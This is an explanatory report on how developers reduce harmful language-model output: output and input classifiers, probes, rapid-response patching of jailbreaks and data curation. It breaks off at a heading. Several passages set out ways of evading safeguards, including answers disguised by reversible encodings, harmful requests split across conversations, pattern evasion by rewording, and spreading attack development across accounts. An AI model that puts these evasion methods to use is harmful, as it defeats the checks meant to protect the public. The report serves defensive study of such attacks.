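# Blocking Jailbreaks, Filtering Outputs or Curating Training Data: How Well Each Reduces Harmful Language Model Output

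## Where can a developer step in to stop harmful output?

A large language model is a program that generates text one piece at a time, based on patterns in the text it was trained on. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude add software around such a model and offer it to the public as an assistant. These assistants sometimes produce output their developers want to prevent, such as instructions for a weapon, abuse, help with fraud, or stereotyped descriptions of an ethnic group. Developers try to reduce such output by patching against prompts known to cause it, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and changing its training data.

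Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a poisonous gas at home and gets correct instructions. The developer could have stepped in at six points: the training documents that contained the chemistry, pretraining, post-training, the system prompt, the user's prompt and the finished answer. A change can alter the facts and skills the model has from training, how it tends to use them when someone asks, or only what reaches the user.

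### From the answer back to the documents

A developer's last chance to step in is after the model has written its answer but before the user reads it. An output filter checks the answer at this point, often along with the prompt, and can stop the answer from reaching the user. The simplest filters compare the text with a blocklist of words, phrases or patterns, and block the text or send it for review if they find a match. More flexible filters use a classifier, a trained model that scores how likely the text is to be harmful. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the system withholds the answer or passes the request to a different model.

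In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and when they flag a request, a less capable model answers it. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of security organisations without the cybersecurity safeguards. The November 2026 versions work the same way, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable therefore still has all of Mythos's capabilities, and the classifiers change only what reaches the user.

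A new blocklist entry can take effect within minutes, but a new classifier takes longer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government restricted access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 after learning of a technique for getting past its safeguards. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a classifier to block that technique.

The user's prompt comes one step earlier. A filter can block it before the model starts to answer, and a developer who notices a pattern of misuse can close the account. Both measures take effect immediately and don't change the model. Attackers also do most of their work here. A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should have blocked. Many jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works for most harmful requests in a domain. According to the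 Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by an association of large AI developers, adding information to the prompt can also make up for its absence from the training data.

The developer places a system prompt before the user's words, with standing instructions that the model processes in every conversation. Editing it is a very quick way to change the model's behaviour. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the rollout on a Friday, pushed a new system prompt late on Sunday night, and on Monday began to restore the earlier model, which took around 24 hours. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) published a comparison of the two system prompts, and the older one included an instruction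 to adapt to the user's tone and preference.

An edit of this kind changes the model's tendencies only while the text stays in place. It can also supply facts. In August 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a notice to Claude about the suspension of Fable 5, which happened after the model's training data ended. Claude can report the suspension because the notice is part of the conversation. If Anthropic deleted the notice, Claude would no longer have this information, because the model itself has not changed.

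To change the model itself, a developer has to train it. Post-training is the later stage of training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some of them. OpenAI describes two steps. First, people or existing models write ideal answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Then the model produces its own answers to a range of prompts, the developer scores each one using reward signals, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, for instance by including refusals among the ideal answers.

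OpenAI released five major updates of GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training. Reverting to an old version is much faster than making a new one. Post-training mainly changes what a model tends to do, so a model that refuses to explain how to make a poisonous gas may still contain the relevant chemistry. Experimental "unlearning" methods are a partial exception because they try to suppress particular knowledge that a model has already acquired.

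The model learned the chemistry during pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, reports that this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and takes weeks or months. During pretraining, a developer can still change which documents come next and in what proportions. Afterwards the options are worse, because training does not store documents as separate entries, so nobody can find the page on poisonous gas inside the finished model and delete it.

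Finally, a developer can step in at the training documents. Data curation means choosing, removing, rewriting, labelling or adding training text to change what a model learns. Data filtering is the part of curation that removes text before training. Its tools resemble those used for filtering outputs: the Frontier Model Forum lists keyword filters and automated classifiers for finding documents about weapons or detailed methods of attack. Curation takes far longer to have an effect, however, because removing a document doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The developer sees the benefit only in the next model that goes through pretraining. The advantage is that curation changes what the model knows. It can also affect what the model tends to do, though knowledge and behaviour respond differently to data filtering.

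### Spot patches, filters, curation and the refusals they supplement

A spot patch is any fix aimed at one reported jailbreak or bad output, wherever in the system the developer makes it. After the poisonous-gas answer, a developer could add a phrase to a blocklist, add a sentence to the system prompt, retrain a classifier on examples of the reported technique, or put the offending prompt, paired with a refusal, into the next round of post-training. An output filter targets a whole category of content, regardless of who asks for it or how they phrase the request. The two can overlap. The classifier that Anthropic trained in June 2026 was part of its output filter and also a spot patch, because the company built it to stop one technique that researchers had reported. Unlike both, data curation can begin without a bad answer or even a finished model.

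All of these safeguards supplement refusal training. If refusal training always worked, the model would decline to explain the gas, and there would be little left to patch or filter. It sometimes fails, and developers repair it partly by adversarial training, in which they construct attacks or collect them from outsiders and train the model to handle them properly. This requires specific examples of failure, so developers and attackers are caught in what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as an ongoing "cat and mouse" game.

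A filter can catch an answer that the model should have refused to write, and data curation can reduce how much the model needs to refuse. Engineers call combining safeguards like these defence in depth, or the Swiss cheese model, because one layer can cover holes in another. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering pretraining data, applies the idea to training data and later safeguards together. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) go further in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, describing safety as at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model.

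How much of that system the developer controls depends on how it releases the model. When the developer runs the model on its own computers, every prompt passes through its filters, and a fix applies to all users at once. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and modify its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. The developer cannot recall these copies or make anyone install an update. Someone who runs a copy can leave out the output filter, replace the system prompt, and train the model further to undo its refusals. Curating the training data still affects these copies, although further training can put back the knowledge that was removed.

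### Four kinds of harm

"Harmful output" covers at least four things. The first is dangerous knowledge, which is information that would materially help someone cause serious damage, such as a method for making a pathogen more dangerous. This content is harmful however politely it is worded. The second is toxic language, such as insults, threats and slurs, where the harm comes from the wording and a reader can usually point to the harmful words.

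Whether a model complies with a harmful request depends on its disposition. A model that writes a fraudulent email on request reveals no secret, since any competent writer could do the same, but it does the work for the fraudster. The poisonous-gas answer required both knowledge of the chemistry and a disposition to provide it, so a developer could in principle have prevented the answer by removing either one.

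Bias against groups is the hardest of the four to see in a single answer. It means describing or treating people worse because of the group they belong to, and it may show only as a pattern across many answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model that leaves out restaurants in poorer areas when asked for recommendations. Each list looks harmless, so an output filter that examines answers one at a time has nothing obvious to block.

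Harmful output is harder to stop when the harm depends on the user's purpose. The same report describes a user who asks about key weaknesses in national strategies for responding to biological threats. An official who wants to repair the weaknesses needs the same answer as an attacker who wants to exploit them. Such information is called dual-use because it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. A developer who sees only the text often cannot tell which purpose the user has.

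### What to measure

The usual measure of a safeguard's effectiveness is the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain a harmful answer. This rate is easy to compute but can be misleading. Suppose a developer collects 200 jailbreak prompts that users have reported, and 160 of them (80%) work. After the developer trains a classifier on all 200, only 4 of them (2%) work. In the same week, outsiders write 200 new prompts using techniques that nobody has reported, and 120 of those (60%) work.

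Both later figures are correct and describe the same system. The 2% figure shows that the classifier blocks prompts the developer trained it on. It is very weak evidence of how the classifier handles other prompts, and attackers who find that the old prompts fail will stop using them.

An attack success rate also depends on the number of tries. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. The rate per attempt is therefore different from the rate per persistent attacker, even when both are called the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many claims about which system is safer rest on mismatched comparisons like this, or on measurements that do not capture what they are supposed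 to. Two attack success rates are directly comparable only if the testers used the same harmful requests, the same number of tries and the same definition of a harmful answer.

A filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a filter's false positive rate matters too. A false positive is harmless text that a filter blocks or removes, and the false positive rate is the share of all harmless text that is blocked or removed. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but this is not a false positive rate, because it counts justified interventions along with mistaken ones and divides by all sessions. Some false positives are deliberate, since Anthropic sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful, a zone it calls the safety margin. Widening the margin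 lets fewer harmful requests through but turns away more legitimate users.

Loss of useful ability means that the model itself does some useful tasks worse, or can no longer do them, after the developer adds a safeguard. Testers measure it by giving the model ordinary tasks before and after the change, or by comparing two models trained with and without the safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum gives an example from biology, where training text on pathogens also enables a model to help with vaccines. A false positive in a conversation deprives one user of one answer, whereas a false positive in data filtering removes a harmless document from the model's training data. Removing one such document hardly affects what the model can do, but removing a whole field of them might.

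Safeguards can use computer time at different stages. *SoK* (2026), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, separates defences that use it during training from those that add work each time someone uses the model, and divides the second group into those that need a single extra pass and those that need repeated rounds. A developer screens a collection of documents once, however many people later use the model, while the total time spent checking conversations grows with every prompt.

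Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives further training or other changes to the model's parameters. To test it, researchers act as someone who has the parameters, train the model on the kind of material the safeguard was meant to keep out, and record how much training it takes for the unwanted ability to return. This may be the most important measure for an open-weight model. It also matters somewhat for closed models, because some developers let customers train a hosted model further and because someone could steal the parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, found no publicly confirmed case of such a theft up to December 2025.

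## How well do filters on prompts and answers work?

A blocklist takes little computing power and is easy to check, because anyone can look up whether a word is on it. It can keep a fixed set of slurs out of a chatbot's answers. It does badly at blocking recipes for a poisonous gas, because users can ask for one without using any suspicious words, and chemistry teachers use those words every day. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish syntactic rules, which concern the characters in a text, from semantic rules, which concern its meaning. A blocklist can perfectly enforce a syntactic rule such as "contains no slur from this list", but no list of words captures a semantic rule such as "gives no instructions for illegal acts".

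Developers therefore moved to classifiers, which learn from labelled examples and can recognise a dangerous request in unfamiliar wording. Early ones scored text for broad categories such as sexual content, violence and self-harm. But nobody can predict exactly which texts a classifier will stop. The fullest public evidence on how well classifiers work comes from Anthropic, which has published the design, drawbacks and many of the failures of the classifiers that guard its Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

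### From written rules to a working filter

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, begin by writing a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English for what the filter should block and what it should allow. Their constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up production of restricted chemicals, but permits explanations of household chemicals, common medications and high-school chemistry. Anthropic's blog post about the same work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives a shorter example in which recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. Without the list of permitted topics, the classifier blocks too much ordinary chemistry.

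Sharma and colleagues then use a language model without refusal training to turn the rules into training examples. The model writes prompts for every category and both harmful and harmless answers to them, and the researchers remove any refusals. They produce more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they use another program to generate new attacks. They also add harmless prompts written by contractors. If a new danger appears, the developer can revise the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real users to misuse the model. More training data, more kinds of rewriting and larger classifiers all improved the results.

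The examples are used to adapt two language models into classifiers. The first, an input classifier, scores the whole prompt before Claude answers. It also learns to block attempts to set up a code, since the second classifier could not decode the answer.

The output classifier runs while Claude is still writing, because users expect to see the text as it is written. After each token (a word or part of a word), the classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the answer stops there.

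The system can't resume an answer after stopping it, and the classifier's training has to account for this. Suppose the estimates after each of the first four tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. The system stops at the third token, so the later fall to 0.3 makes no difference. Sharma and colleagues first train the classifier on each separate estimate, then gradually shift to the highest estimate so far, which here gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The user also keeps any text that appeared before the stop. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, the output classifier stopped 117 (1.17%) too late, after harmful information had already appeared.

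### What the 2025 tests measured

For the main automated test, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. Without classifiers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 86% of them, despite its refusal training. With classifiers, that rate fell to 4.4%.

Sharma and colleagues also ran the classifiers on 5,000 real conversations. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 additional refusals, which according to Anthropic was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and nearly all of this extra computing went to reading prompts. In the sample used for this estimate, the average prompt, including the earlier conversation and any documents, was about 19,300 tokens long, and the average answer was about 600.

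The 4.4% figure describes prompts that existed before the test began, and attackers who adapt to a defence can succeed much more often. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, not including Constitutional Classifiers, with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

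In a bounty programme run by Anthropic, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early prototype of its classifiers. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which is too many refusals for a commercial product. The 0.38-point rise in refusals comes from a later filter that the participants never attacked.

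In a week-long public challenge in February 2025, anyone could try to get eight chemical-weapons questions past a version of Anthropic's classifiers. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. The classifiers held for five days, but four participants got through all eight questions in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their techniques to be a universal jailbreak. The company pointed out that the challenge was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker could find that out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have patched them.

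Sharma and colleagues used a sample of prompts from the bounty programme to measure what each safeguard contributed. With refusal training alone, about 14% of attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The 14% is much lower than the 86% from the automated test, which also used a Claude model protected only by refusal training, because bounty hunters had reworded their questions to get past classifiers, often until the questions no longer asked for anything very dangerous.

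### The 2026 redesign

Further testing revealed attacks in which the prompt and the answer each looked harmless on their own. For example, an answer that says to warm the second ingredient for ten minutes could come from a cookbook, and only the prompt shows what the ingredient is. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) replaced the two separate classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which scores the unfinished answer together with the prompt. It needed 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model now had to process the answers too.

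A cascade of two classifiers reduces the compute needed for filtering. A small classifier screens every conversation, and a larger one examines only those that the small one flags. Since a flag from the small classifier leads to a second check and not to a refusal, it can be set to flag more readily. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the small classifier passed on about 10% of traffic and used a third as much compute as the large one. If the small classifier uses 1 unit per conversation, screening 100 conversations takes 100 units for the first stage and 30 for the second, compared with 300 for using the large classifier on everything.

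The final system replaces the small classifier with something far cheaper. While Claude processes text, its network computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to choose the next token and normally then discards. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates from these numbers whether the conversation is harmful. At token t, the estimate is

p<sub>t</sub> = σ(W<sup>⊤</sup>ψ<sub>t</sub> + b)

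where ψ<sub>t</sub> is the list of activations, W holds one learned weight for each of them, and b is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) squeezes the total into a probability, so that a total of 0 gives 50%, a total of 2 gives 88% and a total of −2 gives 12%. Training sets W and b and leaves Claude itself unchanged.

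The probe takes little compute because it reuses processing that Claude has already done. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's Gemma 3 models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

A probe performs poorly if it is simply trained to predict a whole conversation's label at every token, because a harmful conversation may open with several innocent sentences. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd value can't trigger a flag. They also weight the training towards the tokens with the highest scores, so the probe is barely penalized for rating an innocent opening as harmless. With both changes, and with activations from every layer of the network, the probe missed about 1.4%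 of attacks in a set of roughly 7,000 recorded exchanges. This almost matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

The probe and the separate classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the classifier. For those conversations, the system takes a weighted average of the two scores, with 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, using the scores before σ converts them to probabilities. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a blog post on the redesign, argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can control the text of a conversation more easily than the activations inside the model. This is plausible, but the published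 tests were attacks on the whole system, so they don't show how hard the probe itself is to fool.

### What the redesign gained

Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per query sent by red-teamers, the people hired or invited to attack the system. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

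| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per thousand queries | Computing cost, with the old pair at 100% | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

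The final system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but testers found only one in more than 1,700 hours, which is weak evidence for a ranking. If the final system were as vulnerable as the old pair, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time, assuming each discovery is independent. The test conditions also changed. The old pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and two-stage version guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Between the second and third rounds, Anthropic also raised the top bounty and replaced four of the eight questions. The final system is likely an improvement over the old pair, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

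No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system or the two-stage version. But Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether a bounty programme turns up a universal jailbreak therefore depends partly on who takes part and how much time they have, and this applies to the final system's result too.

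The classifiers' costs are easy to misread because Anthropic reports them against three different baselines. The 3.5% in the table is the cost of running the final system's classifiers relative to the old pair. The 40-fold saving that Cunningham and colleagues describe is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four designs. For someone paying for the whole service, the overhead compared with an unguarded model matters more. That overhead was 23.7% for the classifiers in the 2025 paper, and Anthropic estimates that it is about 1% for the final system on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

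In a month of real traffic in December 2025, the final system refused 0.05%, about a third less than the 0.073% the old pair refused on real traffic. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which was a statistically uncertain increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The exchange classifier and the two-stage version refused slightly less than the final system does. The probe's main benefit was a large reduction in computation.

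### Why most flags are wrong

Hardly anyone asks a chatbot how to make a chemical weapon. When the share of conversations that are harmful, called the base rate, is this low, most of a filter's flags can be mistaken even if its false alarm rate is only 0.05%.

If a service handles one million conversations, 100 of them harmful, a filter that catches 95% of the harmful ones raises 95 correct flags. With a false positive rate of 0.38%, it also flags about 3,800 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, so 95 of about 3,895 flags, or 2.4%, are correct. If the false positive rate falls to 0.05% and the filter still catches the same 95 harmful conversations, it raises about 500 false alarms, and 16% of its flags are correct.

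All of these inputs are assumptions, and the number of harmful conversations matters most. If 1,000 of the million conversations were harmful, about 66% of the flags from the filter with a 0.05% false positive rate would be correct. Anthropic's measured 0.05%, like its launch figure for Fable 5, includes justified refusals, so it is not quite a false positive rate.

Whether it is good enough for 16% of flags to be correct depends on what the developer does with them. If a user only loses one answer, 500 mistaken flags in a million conversations may be tolerable. If each flag closed an account, about five out of six closed accounts would belong to innocent users. A first-stage screen that takes little compute makes sense for the same reason, since it leaves the more consequential decision to a better classifier, which receives a much higher proportion of harmful conversations.

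Repeated flags are stronger evidence of misuse than a single one, but false alarms don't fall at random. If they did, five flags on one account would be very surprising, because at a false positive rate of 0.05%, someone who has 100 harmless conversations can expect only 0.05 false alarms. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for questions about chemistry, so a chemist who asks such questions every day could be flagged repeatedly. Filters also make more mistakes with some dialects than with others. Widening the rules can also raise the number of false alarms. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the prototype's constitution, which covered other weapons besides chemical ones, the false positive rate was about 1.74% of Claude traffic.

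### Can a filter ever be complete?

Better classifiers reduce both kinds of error, but two groups of researchers have argued on mathematical grounds that no amount of work could eliminate them.

One of Glukhov and colleagues' three arguments uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. It implies that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible computer program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, such as being malicious. Chatbots write programs, so no filter can correctly judge everything they might write. The theorem assumes idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real ones, but they point out that antivirus software has struggled with a practical version of the problem for decades.

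Suppose a user can tell the model to disguise its answer by any reversible rule, and only the user knows how to undo it. If a filter permits some texts and forbids others, some disguise will always turn a forbidden text into a permitted one. A filter that sees only the answer can't distinguish this disguised text from an innocent one, so it would have to block every answer to be certain of stopping everything harmful.

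This proof assumes that the model can follow any such rule accurately and that the filter sees only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues say that it does not cover filters that examine the prompt and answer together, and that they did not consider filters that use the model's internal activations. The 2026 redesign does both. The proof fits the old output classifier quite well, and that classifier turned out to be vulnerable to disguised answers.

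A user can get around filters by asking for harmless pieces of a harmful whole in separate conversations and putting them together afterwards. Each answer is harmless on its own, so even a filter that classified every conversation correctly would let them through. But the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together, and someone who knows that much needs the chatbot less. This limits the damage for weapons that require expertise, though perhaps not for simpler crimes.

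Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, start from cryptography. Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a fixed amount of work to solve. In the standard version, the maker multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get n, picks a random number r, and hides a message behind the value of

r<sup>(2^t)</sup> mod n

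which is the remainder after dividing r<sup>(2^t)</sup> by n. Anyone else has to square r and take the remainder t times in a row, and as far as anyone knows, extra computers don't speed this up. The maker has a shortcut. Knowing p and q, they can replace the enormous exponent 2<sup>t</sup> with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). If n has 2,048 binary digits and t is a billion, an outsider needs a billion squarings and the maker a few thousand multiplications.

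Ball and colleagues prove that someone could hide a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, inside a prompt that looks statistically just like an innocent one. A model with enough computing time solves the puzzle and obeys the request, but a filter that runs significantly faster than the model can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, and that the filter is much weaker than the model and has no access to the model's internals while in use.

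Ball and colleagues also prove only that a model with this weakness exists. They construct one that checks every prompt for a hidden puzzle, solves it and carries out the instruction. Nobody has deliberately built a commercial chatbot like this, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model's behaviour may be contrived. In their defence, they cite a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that people had regarded as an artificial edge case until thieves used it to take more than $60 million in 2016. Two further theorems cover much more powerful filters, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker through a secret or public key.

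Ball and colleagues prove that a filter on answers can fail even when it has more computing power than the model. Their proof assumes that nobody can tell from the text that it is harmful. One of their examples is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain groups of clients. An expert can recognise instructions for a nerve agent by reading them, so the result is more worrying for hidden bias than for weapons.

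### What if a filter only has to make misuse harder?

These proofs matter to a developer who wants a guarantee that no harmful answer will ever get out. Most developers only want to make misuse require so much time, skill or risk of discovery that few people succeed. The proofs are almost no help in judging whether a filter achieves this, because they establish that a successful attack exists but not how long a real person would need to find one.

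A probe also falls outside the main assumption of Ball and colleagues. It uses computations that the model has already carried out, so if the model has solved a hidden puzzle, the activations may contain some trace of the solution. However, no theorem guarantees that a simple probe would recognise that trace.

There is some evidence that filters hinder even attackers who get past them, because doing so can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using a set of difficult science questions. The model normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The large difference between the attacks suggests that a better one could reduce accuracy less.

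Unreliable answers do most damage to plans with many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a non-expert has a 95% chance of completing each step when the chatbot answers in full, and a 50% chance when it gives half the detail. Based on their most successful red-teamer, they assume that an attacker facing the classifiers gets a full answer 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise. The chance of completing one step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%. The chance of completing ten steps falls from about 60% without classifiers to about 7% with them. This illustrates how small losses build up but shouldn't be used as a forecast, because the model assumes that steps are equally difficult and independent, and that the attacker can't go back and ask again. A universal jailbreak that gave full answers every time would remove the benefit.

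The time needed to find an attack is less reassuring. Red-teamers reported that universal jailbreaks against the old pair of classifiers took 27 hours on average to find. The only one found against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The single high-risk vulnerability in the final system, which was not universal, took 30 hours, less than a working week. Most of the red-teamers had experience of jailbreaking, so a beginner would presumably take longer.

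Automation could make filters even easier to get past. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, announced an automated method that had produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and got past the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5. The institute identified Anthropic's system by its record in the 2025 public challenge, so it is unclear how the final 2026 design would do. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, one of the institute's testers describes finding attacks on both companies' safeguards, reporting them and helping to fix them.

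Willison noted in June 2026 that Anthropic still said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos. The company described the jailbreak that prompted the US government to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as potentially narrow.

The UK AI Security Institute says the automated attack is difficult to stop within any single conversation but sets off many flags while it is being developed. A company that counts flags by account might therefore notice the attacker and close the account before the jailbreak is finished. However, an attacker can spread the work over many accounts, and can share the finished jailbreak with people whose accounts have never been flagged.

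## How well does blocking a known jailbreak work?

When a developer learns of a jailbreak, the easiest response is to add the exact prompt to a blocklist. This stops everyone who copies the prompt unchanged, and it causes almost no false positives, because nobody types a long jailbreak prompt by accident. An exact match fails as soon as an attacker changes the wording. Suppose a jailbreak always mentions an invented "lantern protocol". The developer can write a pattern that also catches "Lantern-Protocol" and "protocol of the lantern", but an attacker can get past it by renaming the protocol the "candle procedure". A good patch has to block the technique behind the prompt, and the developer may have only one or two examples of that technique.

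Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, ran the main controlled test of how much a few examples of a jailbreak help in blocking it. They doubted that fixed defences would hold, since attackers had publicly broken some of the best ones within hours of release. They proposed accepting that some jailbreaks will work, watching for them, and blocking each technique soon after it appears. The models in their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, are now old, so the exact numbers are out of date, but the method is still in use. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic adopted it for its safeguards.

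### Turning one jailbreak into a thousand examples

A classifier trained on a single jailbreak prompt may learn to recognise only that prompt, so Peng and colleagues used a language model to write more examples, a step they call proliferation. They gave the model one observed jailbreak and a different harmful request, and told it to summarise the jailbreak's strategy and apply it to the new request. They did this 1,000 times for each technique. Because the requests vary while the strategy stays roughly the same, a classifier trained on these prompts should be more likely to learn the strategy.

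They used the results to build five kinds of patch, all of which act on the prompt before the model starts to answer.

- Text patterns are an automated version of the blocklist. A language model writes a pattern for each known or generated jailbreak and gets up to five tries. The researchers discard patterns that also match prompts from a collection of harmless ones, and the system blocks any prompt that matches a pattern they kept.
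- The retrained classifier starts from Llama Guard 2, a ready-made model from Meta that screens prompts. Peng and colleagues trained it further on 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless prompts.
- The embedding classifier is much smaller. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts of similar meaning, and a weighted sum of those numbers gives the probability of a jailbreak.
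- In the version with examples, Llama Guard 2 stays as it is, but each time it judges a prompt it also receives the five most similar known jailbreaks for comparison.
- The defensive suffix doesn't block anything. The system adds a short text to the end of the user's prompt, such as a reminder to follow ethical guidelines, so that the chatbot itself is more likely to refuse.

Peng and colleagues tested the patches against six published families of attack on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used 100 harmful requests to produce the examples for building the patches, another 100 to test the patches against the same attacks, and a third 100 to test them against altered versions of the attacks that were not used to build them. To check how the patches affected ordinary users, they counted refusals on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT queries from which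 its makers had filtered inappropriate content.

### Results on old attacks and new variants

With one example per family, the retrained classifier cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the same attacks and 93.6% on the variants. These reductions are relative, so if half of all attempts had worked before the patch, about 2 in 1,000 would still work using the same attacks and about 32 in 1,000 using the variants. An attacker who made the kind of change that Peng and colleagues tried would therefore succeed about 16 times as often as one who reused the same attacks.

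Text patterns also did well on the same attacks, cutting the success rate more than 15-fold after one example. They did much worse on variants, as did the embedding classifier. This fits the lantern example, since a pattern depends on wording that an attacker can easily change. The version that shows examples to the guard lost less of its effect on variants. The suffix sometimes worked better on variants than on the original attacks, but it was weaker overall than the retrained classifier.

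Much of the retrained classifier's advantage came from the generated examples. When Peng and colleagues filled the training set with copies of the one observed jailbreak, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over the old attacks and the variants. With 1,000 generated attempts per family, the average fell to about 1.3%, even though many of the attempts were poor imitations. The quality of the model that wrote them mattered less. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest cut the success rate by about 40%, and the improvement was uneven.

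All five patches made the system refuse more harmless queries, and the retrained classifier had the smallest effect. However, the test somewhat favored the classifier. Peng and colleagues adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate at its previous level, and they took its harmless training prompts from WildChat, which they also used to measure refusals. A developer whose customers ask different things from the people in WildChat might see more false positives.

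The researchers also chose the variants in advance. Nobody studied the patched system and tried to get around it, whereas the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' tests did this with other defences. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who know how the patching works may be able to design attacks against it. The 93.6% figure is evidence that a patch can generalise beyond the example it learned from, but not of how long it would last against a determined attacker.

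### Noticing the attack in time

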